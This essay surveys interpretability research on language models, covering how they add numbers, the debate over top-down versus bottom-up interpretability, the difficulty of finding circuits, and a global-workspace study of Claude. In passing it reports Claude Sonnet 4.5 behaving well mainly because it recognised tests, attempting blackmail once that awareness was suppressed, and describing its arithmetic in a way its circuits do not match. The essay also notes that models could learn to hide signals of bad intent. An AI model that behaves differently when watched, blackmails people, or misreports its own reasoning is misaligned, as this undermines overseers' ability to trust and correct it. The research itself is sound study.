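The second-layer heads in Singh and colleagues' network resemble an exaptation, because they contributed to copying and then to the hybrid. Singh and colleagues don't use the term, and copying may not have been the heads' original use, since the hybrid was developing at the same time. Yin and Steinhardt's heads more clearly had one role before another, but nobody has shown that the second role depended on the first.

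Organisms can also reuse parts in a way that networks can't, by switching a gene on in a new tissue, as happened with the crystallins. *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (2025) argues that ordinary neural networks have nothing like genetic switches, and that parts taken from different networks can't easily be recombined because training has tuned their weights to their original surroundings.

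Saphra suggests that the neurons that respond only to cats may be vestigial, like the human tailbone. If a network does better without them, they are unnecessary, but a vestige must also have been useful once. These neurons could instead have been side effects from the start, which Chen and colleagues compare to spandrels. The two heads whose removal improved the result at step 32,000 are better candidates, because they had helped earlier. But they may have taken on other tasks by then, so showing that they were vestigial would require tests on many tasks.

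Hitchhiking fits worst, because gradient descent has no chromosomes to tie a useless change to a helpful one. A similar effect would need another cause, such as weights that serve two purposes. In Singh and colleagues' network, changes that help the hybrid also make copying easier to learn, because both use the second layer. The researchers call this "coopetition", a mixture of cooperation and competition, and do not compare it to hitchhiking. Copying itself was also useful, unlike the passenger mutations in yeast.

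Unlike most evolutionary biologists, researchers who study training can save every stage and run the process again with one thing changed. Saphra also recommends comparing many runs from different random starts. If a structure and an ability vary together across these runs, they are more likely to be connected. Chen and colleagues made this comparison for BERT and found no correlation between attention to grammatical neighbours and the model's abilities, which is another reason to doubt that more of this attention means better grammar.

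### Whether the history is necessary

Researchers can often establish how a finished network works without knowing how it was trained. Saphra accepted in The Gradient that some claims don't require observing training, just as ancient people could tell that eyes see. Yao and colleagues tested their final circuit of 18 neurons and one head in the finished model, and it also worked on sentences from Wikipedia. In principle, tests on the finished model are enough to establish a part's causal-role function.

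Saphra replied in Quanta Magazine that such tests are easy to misread. If shutting off a neuron ruins a model's French, the neuron may handle French, or it may interact strongly with many other parts. She argues that a structure is more likely to be responsible for an ability if the two arise together in training. This timing is useful evidence, but a third change could have caused both, and she agrees that causal claims require interventions. Swapping activity, as researchers do to test causal abstraction, addresses her worry more directly than studying checkpoints does.

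Checkpoints are more useful for finding out why a part is there and how long an explanation will stay true. Someone who correctly identified the two heads that carried number information early in the training of the billion-parameter Pythia model would have been wrong about the finished model, and its answers would have given little sign of the change.

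## How language models add two numbers

Choosing between "is" and "are" splits into sub-tasks that stayed the same while the parts of the Pythia models changed. Addition splits into more familiar sub-tasks, which children learn at school. To add 36 and 59, they add the units (6 + 9 = 15), write down the 5 and carry the 1, then add the tens and the carried digit (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). A researcher who expected a language model to add this way would look for parts that add the units, register the carry and add the tens.

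### Two paths to 95

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) follows this sum through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, and finds that the model works out the last digit and the rough size of the answer in parallel.

On one path, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a "lookup" feature for this combination, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. On the other path, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. (A third path has intermediate precision.) Of the numbers that end in 5, 95 is the closest to 92, so the two results together determine the answer.

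The lookup feature resembles the first step of the school method, since it acts as an entry in a memorised table of single-digit sums. But the graph shows no separate step for carrying. The model doesn't need one because the rough path estimates the sum of the whole numbers rather than of their tens digits, so the estimate already includes the carried ten.

The model needs an intermediate step, such as the lookup step, because a feature that reads the two numbers directly cannot respond only to pairs that sum to 5. Such a feature receives some input f(a) from the first number and some input g(b) from the second, and is active exactly when the total is above a threshold, which we can set at zero. If it were active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, then f(1) + g(4) and f(2) + g(3) would both be positive, so all four terms together would have a positive total. The same four terms make up f(1) + g(3) and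 f(2) + g(4), so at least one of these must also be positive. The feature would therefore also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5.

The model also uses the lookup feature outside arithmetic problems. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found it active in an academic citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the volume's year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When they replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998. The feature therefore does a single job that serves several tasks, and the genome of Robby the robot had no way to encode a part like this.

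### How the graph was made and tested

To work with features instead of single neurons, Ameisen and colleagues trained a second network to imitate Haiku's layers of neurons with 30 million features, of which only about 235 are active at a time. From these they built an attribution graph, a diagram of how features lead to one particular answer:

1. They substitute the features for the neurons and leave the attention heads in place.
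2. For the prompt they are studying, they hold the attention weights at the values these had in the real model. Wherever the imitation falls short, they add an error term, so that the output matches exactly.
3. Each feature's input is now a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, error terms and the words of the prompt. The contribution of feature s to feature t is A = a·w, where a is how active s is and w is the strength of the connection. These contributions are the arrows in the graph.
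4. They remove the features that have little influence on the answer, and group similar ones by hand.

The graph describes the imitation, so its arrows are only hypotheses about Haiku. To test them in Haiku itself, the researchers set each feature in a group to the negative of its normal value. Reversing the last-digit features of either number suppressed the whole last-digit path and left the rough path mostly intact, while reversing the rough-size features did the opposite. This is good evidence that the two paths are separate.

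The finer details are less certain. When the "ends in 6" features were reversed, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, reversing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The researchers also usually reported the layer where an intervention had the largest effect, which makes a graph easier to confirm.

The imitation reproduced the output of Haiku's neurons with a normalised error of 21.7 per cent. For a smaller, 18-layer model, the features without error terms picked the same next token as the original on only half of a varied set of prompts. The graphs also take the attention weights as given, so they can't explain why a head attended where it did. Lindsey and colleagues say they got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. None of these figures is specific to addition, and the researchers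 chose not to measure how much of the behaviour their simplified diagrams would reproduce.

### How the model described its method

After Haiku answered 95, Lindsey and colleagues asked how it got that answer. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. But the graph for 95 in this conversation contained the same kinds of features as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that training produced the two abilities separately. The model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, while gradient descent shaped the circuit that does the sum according to whether its answers were right.

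This was a single exchange, and the reply was partly right, because the model does look up 6 and 9. But a model trained on many arithmetic lessons would probably produce this reply whatever its circuits do, so the reply is poor evidence about the mechanism.

The mismatch between a model's written reasoning and its computation can be greater on harder problems. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* reports one case in which the model wrote that it had used a calculator, while the graph indicated that it had guessed. Anthropic's post *tracing the thoughts of a large language model* reports that when the prompt suggested an answer, the model started from that number and found steps that led to it.

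### Many rules, or a rotation

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied arithmetic in individual neurons. To find which components do the arithmetic, they replaced each component's activity with its activity on a different problem and measured how much the answer changed. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the final position, where neurons in the later layers produce the answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, are enough to do this.

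Most of these neurons follow a simple rule. One is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others are active when the first number is even, or when the result leaves a particular remainder after division by some number. Together, the neurons give 158 the highest score as the answer to 226 − 68, although no single rule picks it out. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

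They then ablated all the neurons for one kind of rule at a time. Accuracy on problems to which the rule applied fell from 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points, and it fell less on other problems. Ablating neurons from several rules that applied to the same problem reduced accuracy far more. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought it close to zero.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, began with how models represent numbers. They found that a formula with nine terms describes much of a model's activity for a number a:

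helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

Here C is a table of fitted constants. Each T gives a circle on which positions repeat every T steps. The first term adds a straight line, which stretches the circles into a helix. The circle for T = 10 represents the last digit, since numbers that share one, such as 6, 16 and 36, fall at the same point.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" proposes that models add by rotation, like the small networks that use the Clock algorithm for modular addition. Numbers are placed on circles, and on a circle with period T, each full turn covers T numbers. For 36 + 59, the angles on the circle for T = 10 are 216 and 324 degrees. They add up to 540, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees, the position of 5. On the circle for T = 100, the angles are 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, and their total of 342 is the position of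 95.

To test the helix, they ran GPT-J on a sum with one wrong number and replaced its activity for that number with the formula's value for the right one. This raised the right answer's score 86 per cent as much as inserting the real activity did. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit just any data.

| | Ameisen and colleagues | Nikankin and colleagues | Kantamneni and Tegmark |
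|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude 3.5 Haiku, an 18-layer model | Llama3-8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3.1-8B |
| Tasks | Adding numbers from 0 to 99 | Four operations on numbers that form a single token (up to 1,000 in Llama3-8B) | Mainly adding numbers from 0 to 99 |
| Causal test | Reversing groups of features | Ablating neurons that share a rule | Replacing activity with a formula's values |
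| Share accounted for | Not measured for the simplified graph | 96% of performance, by the circuit | About 75% of performance, by formulas for GPT-J's key neurons |

The percentages measure different things. The 96 per cent shows that Nikankin and colleagues found the right place in the network, but they calculated it before describing what the neurons there do. They matched 91 per cent of the most important neurons to at least one rule. However, they had chosen the kinds of rule by looking at the neurons, and a match required an overlap of only about 60 per cent. The 75 per cent comes from a stricter test of an explanation, because Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the neurons' real inputs with their own formulas.

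### Whether the accounts conflict

The two teams studied two of the same models, so differences between models can't by themselves reconcile their accounts. But many of their findings are compatible. Suppose a neuron reads cos(2π(s − 5)/10) from the circle for the last digit of the sum s. This value is 1 if s ends in 5, 0.81 if it ends in 4 or 6, and lower otherwise. If the neuron is active only when the value is above 0.9, it implements the rule "the sum ends in 5". Nikankin and colleagues would list it as a heuristic, and Kantamneni and Tegmark would fit it with a wave.

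Ameisen and colleagues likewise regard both accounts as broadly consistent with theirs. Their last-digit and rough-size paths resemble high- and low-precision versions of the rotation. Their features resemble the heuristics but feed into one another, so they call them a "graph of heuristics". Kantamneni and Tegmark found the helices for a and b at an early stage and the helix for a + b later, but could not isolate the step that turns the first two into the third. Lookup features perform a step of this kind in Haiku and may do the same in GPT-J, though nobody has shown this.

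The accounts do not fit together completely. Some features in Haiku respond to sums that begin with particular digits, which a few waves cannot describe. The helix for a + b also fits Llama3.1-8B less well than the other two models, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think this model likely uses modified algorithms. It seems most likely that the three teams are largely describing one kind of mechanism at different levels, with some rules that the helix does not capture. Whether such a mechanism counts as an algorithm depends partly on how the term is defined. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still lists as an open problem a unified understanding of how language models do arithmetic.

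### Word problems, written working and calculators

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether models use the same neurons when a calculation is presented differently. They gave three Llama-3 models the same calculations as bare symbols, word problems and Python code. The most important neurons overlapped across all three formats, and the overlap was greatest among the top 50 to 100 in each layer. When a model solved a problem in one format but not in another, they copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97 per cent of the failed additions and subtractions.

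The paper concludes that the failures come from the same circuit in a different state, not from a separate circuit. That may be right, but the experiment is weaker evidence than the percentage makes it seem. The researchers copied activity from layers where the answer is already present, so they may simply have transferred the successful run's answer to the failed run.

In all these addition experiments, the model had to produce the answer directly. Many current models write out their working first or send the sum to a calculator, so the findings may not apply to them. When a model writes out a calculation, each digit it writes becomes an input to the next step. The school method could then accurately describe the written procedure, even if lookup features supply the single-digit sums. Researchers could test this by altering a written carry and checking whether the final answer changes.

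If the model uses a calculator, another program does the adding, so neither a helix nor a set of heuristics would explain why the total is correct. The model has to call the calculator when a sum is needed, pass it the right numbers and copy the result.

### Which mistakes the school method predicts

The school method still predicts the model's answer whenever the model is right, which for Llama3.1-8B was 98 per cent of sums of two numbers below 100. It also correctly implies that the last digit of the answer depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and Haiku has a separate path for working out that digit.

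GPT-J's mistakes in addition don't seem to come from failing to carry, though a teacher would probably suspect that. When the model gave a wrong number, it was 10 too low in 45.7 per cent of cases and 10 too high in 27.9 per cent, and someone who forgets to carry gets an answer that is 10 too low. But Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant tendency for the answers that were 10 too low to come from sums that require a carry. They trace the errors to how the model converts its helical representation of the sum into an answer. The scores of possible answers rise and fall with a period of 10, so numbers 10 away from the right one also score highly. The scores also tend to decline as the numbers get larger, which would explain why answers are more often too low than too high, and why the model does worse on larger numbers.

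Carrying causes errors in a model that handles numbers one digit at a time. Qwen3-4B receives 36 as a 3 and a 6, whereas GPT-J receives it as a single token. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers. They could read the last digit of a column's sum from the model's final-layer activity with 98.6 per cent accuracy, and the carry into the column with 96.8 per cent.

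However, the model writes the leftmost digit first, so it needs each carry before it has written the digits to the right. Wen and colleagues propose that it estimates a continuous quantity Φ and rounds it down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the hundreds column adds up to 5. The parts to its right add up to 23 + 92 + 36 = 151, so Φ is 1.51, the carry is 1 and the digit is 6. If the estimate contains random noise of size σ, the chance of a wrong carry is

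P = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ),

where δ is the part of Φ after the decimal point and Q(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds z. They estimated σ at about 0.05. At that level of noise, the formula makes an error almost impossible when Φ is 1.51 but gives it a chance of about 34 per cent when Φ is 1.98. The measured errors did cluster near whole numbers, and the curve explained 80 per cent of the variation in error rates. Someone who adds the columns from the right has no such reason to find 198 harder than 151.

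Reading a quantity from a model's activity doesn't prove that the model uses it, so Wen and colleagues also shifted the activity towards a higher or lower carry. The digit changed accordingly, and cases near a boundary needed a smaller shift, although the researchers report this in detail for only one set of columns. They also recalculated each digit from the column sum and carry read from the activity, and got the right digit 86.7 per cent of the time. Substituting the true column sum raised this to 90.5 per cent, and substituting the true carry raised it to 96.0 per cent. Carrying is therefore this model's weak point, as the school method implies, but the method can't be used to predict which carries will go wrong.

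## Whether to start from behaviour or from components

The school method of addition is only a partial guide to how language models add. Interpretability researchers disagree about whether to begin with a functional decomposition like this one or to take the network apart first and see what is there. They usually call these approaches top-down and bottom-up, but people use both terms in several ways.

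### Three meanings of "top-down"

In *Cognitive Science as Reverse Engineering* (1994), Dennett pointed out that researchers apply the terms both to ways of doing research and to models. Psychologists, for example, call perception top-down when stored knowledge influences it, as when someone who expects a chess move understands "Con to Ping-4" as "pawn to King-4". In disputes about how to explain a system, "top-down" can mean three things:

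- The order of investigation. Researchers start from a behaviour or a hypothesised task and then look for the parts responsible.
- The level of the finished explanation. Researchers describe what the system computes, or by what steps, and leave out the neurons or weights.
- The use of an assumed goal. Researchers suppose that the system is good at something in particular, and infer what its parts must be like.

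Researchers can start from components and reach an abstract description, or start from a behaviour without assuming that the system was made for it. Nanda and colleagues examined a network's weights and activity to find out how it did modular addition, and arrived at an abstract description in terms of angles. When Jonas and Kording disabled a processor's transistors, they started from its ability to run *Donkey Kong*, but didn't suppose that it was made for that game. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) want to start at a lower level than the trained network's parts, with the equations that update its weights. But they hope to derive coarse statistics of the whole network, much as physicists describe a gas without following each molecule.

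Starting from an assumed goal is riskiest with evolved systems. Marr thought it hopeless to model the mind by starting with the action of neurons, and wanted researchers to get clear about the task first. Dennett had championed functional decomposition, but he thought reverse engineers were too ready to assume that a design is optimal. Human engineers insulate parts from one another to guard against unforeseen side effects. Evolution has no foresight, so it produces many designs whose parts interfere and keeps the few in which the interference happens to help. Thompson's tone detector fits this description well. Elsewhere, Dennett contrasted a bureaucratic design, in which someone defines the jobs and then fills them, with a design that gives small roles to activity that originally had no function.

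The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared starting from behaviour and starting from components to digging a tunnel from both sides of a mountain. He told a student who had asked about Dennett's essay that the diggers won't necessarily meet (Harnad 1996).

### Arguments for each starting point

In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues proposed representation engineering, which they called a top-down approach. Researchers choose a concept such as honesty, compare a network's activity on prompts that differ in that respect, and treat the difference as the network's direction for the concept. They can then monitor this direction, or add it to the activity to change the network's behaviour, without knowing what any single neuron contributes.

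Dan Hendrycks, who worked on that proposal, and Laura Hiscott defended this kind of approach in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argued that a large model is too complex to explain from its smallest parts in terms a person could follow. Meteorologists predict the weather from higher-level patterns rather than by tracking molecules, and on this view interpretability researchers should look for higher-level patterns too.

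*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey et al., 2025) argues for starting from components. A network may not use human concepts, so researchers who search for concepts chosen in advance may miss what the network represents. The paper proposes decomposing the network into parts, describing what each part does, and then testing those descriptions.

These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because the comparison with weather is about the level of explanation, while Sharkey and colleagues are mainly concerned with the order of investigation. Researchers can accept both by starting from the components and looking for a high-level description of them, as Nanda and colleagues did. But looking for a chosen concept instead has the advantage that researchers know at once what a successful result would mean.

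Williams and colleagues favour combining the two approaches, as Bechtel and Richardson's procedure already does. In practice, the two sides disagree mostly about where to spend effort.

### The pragmatic and ambitious programmes

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. The team now chooses a practical problem in AI safety and measures progress on a "proxy task", a smaller version of the problem that researchers can test on current models.

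Its main example concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0 per cent, largely because it recognised that it was being tested. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activity associated with being tested. When they subtracted this direction, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. They had learned something important about the model while understanding very little of how it worked. However, the DeepMind team acknowledges that it is hard to be sure such a change comes from removing the model's awareness of the test and not from a side effect of the intervention.

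The team was also disappointed with its earlier work on sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that describe a model's activity using a few features at a time from a long list. For much of 2024 it tried to make these features reproduce the activity more accurately, but it didn't know what a given amount of error implied. It learned more from practical tests, such as a test of its prediction that classifiers built from a few features would work better on unfamiliar data. The prediction was mostly false. The features were still good for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as whether a name is one the model can recall facts about, as one would expect of a method that starts from components.

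The team gives other reasons for doubting that complete reverse engineering is feasible. Features can be spread across layers, and networks often compensate when researchers disable a part. Current models also produce long chains of reasoning and use tools, so a full explanation would have to cover much more than one pass through the network. The team doesn't think others should stop trying, but it would judge their methods by practical results as well.

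Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defends the goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares it to using a debugger, which lets a programmer watch a program run step by step. Without one, the programmer inserts commands that print a few values at a time and can spend a long time working from a wrong assumption. Gao also expects future AI systems to be very different from current ones, and thinks people are more likely to know when a safety method will stop working if they understand why it works now.

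He argues that the ambitious programme can measure its progress, because researchers can replace part of a network's activity with what their explanation predicts and see how much performance suffers. He admits that every existing method scores zero by the strictest measures, so researchers have to use weaker measures and gradually make them stricter. This answers the complaint that the programme lacks feedback, but the zero scores also show how far away full understanding is.

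A commenter on Gao's post argued that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that even a definite answer to one question would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the network that might overturn it. The commenter asked why Gao called the programme ambitious if Gao would settle for answers that are only more reliable than those of other methods. The commenter seems right that certainty is out of reach, but partial explanations can still be much more informative than a direction that changes behaviour for unknown reasons. Another commenter pointed out that training a model against a simple signal of bad intentions could teach it to hide that signal, and that a deeper explanation might be harder to evade.

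Steinhardt (2025), in *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, thinks that researchers in the pragmatic programme pay too little attention to how a network combines simple parts, and that the ambitious programme may be impossible. He proposes training AI assistants to interpret other networks. In his group's version, one network compresses a model's activity into a short list of concepts, and a second network uses only that list to answer questions about the model's behaviour. People can inspect the list, and the assistant can improve with more data and computing power.

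This resembles Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen's idea of counting a person and a computer together as the one who understands. But an assistant could predict behaviour from activity that merely accompanies the cause, such as the activity of the transistors tuned to brightness. Steinhardt also suggests training assistants to predict the results of interventions, which would better test whether they had learned the mechanism.

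### Training a network to be easier to explain

Gao's best evidence comes from networks that he and his colleagues at OpenAI trained to be simple inside. While training small transformers, they forced most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then chose simple tasks and, for each one, removed everything the model didn't need. One task was to close quoted text in code with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. In the resulting circuit, the first layer detects a quotation mark and its type, and an attention head later copies the type to the place where the text should end.

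Gao compares such circuits with one that researchers found in an ordinary model in 2022, for completing sentences like "John gave the drink to". The earlier circuit contained over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, which makes more than 1,500 channels, and it left out the layers of neurons between the heads. The new circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao's team also used a somewhat stricter test, replacing the activity of everything outside the circuit with its average over ordinary text. The earlier researchers averaged only over sentences of the kind they were studying.

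The comparison involves different tasks and different models, as Gao acknowledges. But Gao and his colleagues also found that the sparse models had much smaller circuits than ordinary models that predict text equally well. This resembles Clune and colleagues' result that networks become more modular when their connections are penalised.

At a given size, models with fewer non-zero weights have simpler circuits but are worse at predicting text. Larger models reduce this disadvantage, but the researchers found it hard to keep the circuits understandable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, far fewer than leading language models have. Neurons and connections picked at random from the sparse models are also much harder to interpret than those in the chosen circuits.

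These experiments therefore show that a network can perform some language tasks with parts people understand, but they don't show that ordinary training produces such parts. Gao guesses that the method could be extended to existing models. He doesn't expect sparse training itself to work for the largest ones, but he thinks a fully understood small model might reveal patterns that recur in bigger ones.

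The work also mixes the meanings of "top-down". Gao's team wants explanations at the level of individual neurons and connections, but starts each search from a task that a person has chosen.

### How hard it is to find the smallest circuit

Researchers can record and change anything in an artificial network, but Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) proved in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* that this access does not make finding circuits mainly a matter of effort. They studied two versions of the search for a small circuit in plain networks of layered neurons without attention. The circuit must give the same output as the whole network on a single input in the first version, and on every possible input in the second.

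Both problems are NP-hard. If, as nearly all computer scientists believe, P ≠ NP, no method can solve every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size. To prove this, Adolfi and colleagues translated a known hard problem into a network. The problem is to decide whether a diagram of points and lines contains k points that are all joined to one another. They showed how to build a network that has a sufficient circuit of

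k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2

neurons exactly when the diagram contains such a group. For three points, that is 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 neurons. Anyone with a fast general method for finding small circuits could therefore also solve the problem about points and lines.

The search remains hard even if we look only for small circuits. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ ways to choose eight neurons from 1,000, and under another standard conjecture, no method can make the explosive growth in computing time depend only on the size of the circuit. Approximation doesn't fully solve the problem either. Adolfi and colleagues proved that no fast method can always find a circuit as close to the smallest size as we like, or always find one within a fixed number of neurons of it. Their results leave open whether a fast method could guarantee a circuit at most, say, ten times the smallest size.

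Worst-case results like these don't imply that circuits in trained networks are hard to find. The networks in the proof encode puzzles, and training may rarely produce anything like them. Adolfi and colleagues also ruled out fast methods that fail in only a small number of cases, but they counted cases across all possible networks, and trained networks may be a small and unusually easy group. Interpretability researchers also seldom need the smallest circuit, or one that works on every input. They can use a larger one that works on the inputs they care about, although Méloux and colleagues found that several circuits may fit equally well.

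The results also favour neither starting from behaviour nor starting from components. A search for the circuit behind a given behaviour already starts from the behaviour, and Adolfi and colleagues say that top-down theorising faces similar barriers. They recommend restricting the kind of network, as Gao's team did, or using additional knowledge about its structure. Another option is to borrow a theory that predicts what kind of structure to look for.

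### Looking for a global workspace

According to global workspace theory, a theory of conscious access in the brain, many specialised processes, such as those that recognise faces or keep us balanced, run separately and without our awareness. A small amount of information at a time enters a shared workspace, where many of these processes can use it, and people can then talk about it and reason with it. The theory is about how information becomes available for such uses, and it does not settle whether any experience is involved.

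Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Anthropic's Claude models. They first looked for whatever the model was in a position to put into words, then tested whether the same activity had the other properties that the theory ascribes to a workspace. They did this with what they call the Jacobian lens. For each layer ℓ, they calculated

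J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t,

where h_ℓ,t lists the activity at layer ℓ and position t in the text, and h_final,t′ lists the final layer's activity at the same position or a later one. The derivative measures how a slight change in the first affects the second, and the average covers 1,000 texts. Combined with the model's own way of turning final activity into scores for words, J_ℓ gives every word in the vocabulary a direction at that layer. Activity along the direction for "spider" makes the model more disposed to say "spider", now or later. Averaging over many texts separates this general disposition from whatever a concept happens to do in a single sentence.

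Only about 25 of these directions are noticeably active at any moment. The researchers use the name "J-space" for the patterns that a few directions can form together. The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity.

To test what this activity does, they swapped one word's direction for another's:

h_new = h + V(σ(c) − c).

Here V contains the two directions, c lists how much of each is present in h, and σ exchanges the two amounts. The rest of the activity stays the same. For example, the model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. When the researchers swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions, it answered 6, although neither word appeared in the prompt or the answer.

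| Property of a workspace | Test | Result in Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Its contents can be reported | Ask the model to think of an item, such as a sport, then swap in another | The new item reached the top five answers in 88% of trials |
| People can bring a concept to mind | Ask the model to think about citrus fruits while it copies an unrelated sentence | "Orange" was active during the copying |
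| It carries steps of reasoning | Swap the unspoken middle step in 50 two-step questions | The answer changed to match in 70% |
| Many processes can use it | Make the same swap, such as France for China, in different questions | The answer changed to match in 76 of 192 trials |
| Automatic processing doesn't need it | Swap Spanish for French while the model reads a Spanish passage | It continued the passage in Spanish, but named French as the language |

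The first result follows partly from the method, because the researchers chose these directions for their influence on words. Comparing two parts of the same concept is more informative. The researchers measured the model's whole pattern of activity for a concept, split it into a part inside the J-space, with 6 to 7 per cent of the variation, and the remainder, and scaled both to the same strength. Swapping the J-space part put the new item among the top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the remainder.

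They repeated this with 90 questions that required two-step reasoning. Swapping the part inside the J-space changed the answer to match in 61 per cent of cases, compared with 28 per cent for swapping the remainder. When they prevented the second swap from affecting the J-space, its success rate fell to 6 per cent, so most of its effect had passed through the J-space. This is good evidence that activity in the J-space is part of how the model reasons, because a pattern that merely accompanied the reasoning would not have these effects.

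The evidence for general availability is weaker, since most of those swaps failed. Doubling the strength of the swap raised successes to 101 of 192. The swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them there in a way the lens misses. The lens assigns directions only to single tokens, so it can also miss concepts that take several tokens.

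One test of automatic processing used text with a fixed line width. The model broke lines in the right place without any number appearing in the J-space, and swapping numbers there had no effect on the line breaks. When the researchers asked how many characters a line contained, numbers appeared, and a swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model evidently had the information in both cases but used it through different mechanisms.

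They also removed the ten strongest directions at every position across a range of layers, except those for the words the model was about to output. At the highest setting, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while the model could still judge whether sentences were grammatical and answer multiple-choice questions. Its translations and sonnets became worse than those of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Performance on mathematical problems fell less when the model wrote out its working, presumably because the text then contained the intermediate results.

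It is harder to say whether the theory predicted which tasks would suffer. Gurnee and colleagues list recalling a single fact among the tasks that don't need the J-space, but removing the J-space badly affected answers to trivia questions. They also suggest that one could define a task as automatic if it doesn't need the J-space. On that definition, the prediction that automatic tasks don't need it could never fail. The experiments with Spanish and line breaks avoid this problem because they compare different uses of the same information.

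The lens also reveals less about mechanism than the swaps might suggest. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 becoming prominent in successive layers. This supports a functional decomposition into three steps but doesn't show whether the model got 21 with lookup features, a rotation or something else.

A pragmatist could still find the lens useful. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 could have blackmailed someone but never did in 180 trials, and it often remarked that it was being tested. After the researchers removed the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", such remarks fell from 71 to 3 per cent and the model attempted blackmail 13 times.

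### How closely the model resembles the theory

Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment. Neel Nanda replicated some of the findings on a model whose weights are public. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped to develop the neuronal version of global workspace theory, called the study a landmark in consciousness research. They aren't neutral, because the findings support their own theory, but they also identified several differences from the brain. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), they and their colleagues objected first that the study had not demonstrated ignition, in which a stimulus just strong enough for a person to notice either sets off widespread, lasting brain activity or quickly fades, with little in between.

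Gurnee and colleagues then added an experiment in which they blended two countries in a sentence such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". If e_A and e_B are the lists of numbers that represent the two names, the model received

(1 − α)·e_B + α·e_A,

with α varying from 0 to 1. In early layers, the activity followed the blend smoothly. From a little over a third of the way through the network, it was usually close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. Dehaene and Naccache accepted this as a move towards all-or-none behaviour. But the switch also appeared in the model's activity as a whole, where it was only slightly less sharp than in the J-space. Any network that has to settle on one meaning might do the same, so this is fairly weak evidence for a workspace in particular.

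They also thought that 25 active concepts were too many, since most estimates put human working memory at three or four items. Gurnee and colleagues responded by giving the model lists of words. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those it had read were active at a time, and one or two in any single layer. When the list had 80 words from one category, such as animals, nearly all of them, including those the model hadn't reached yet, became active after it read the first few. Many active directions can therefore belong to a single idea. When the list changed from animals to colours, the animal words soon stopped being active.

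The mechanisms also differ. In the brain, according to Dehaene and Naccache, neurons with long fibres connect distant regions, and signals travelling back and forth keep the contents of the workspace active. In Claude, the J-space consists of patterns in the same units that do everything else. Signals pass through the layers only once for each word, and attention carries information forward to later words. Gurnee and colleagues also found no clearly separate specialised processors of the kind the theory describes. Dehaene and Naccache think such details matter for neuroscience but are largely irrelevant to whether a machine could have conscious processing. They matter a great deal for a mechanistic explanation, because someone who looked in Claude for the brain's parts as the theory describes them would not have found them.
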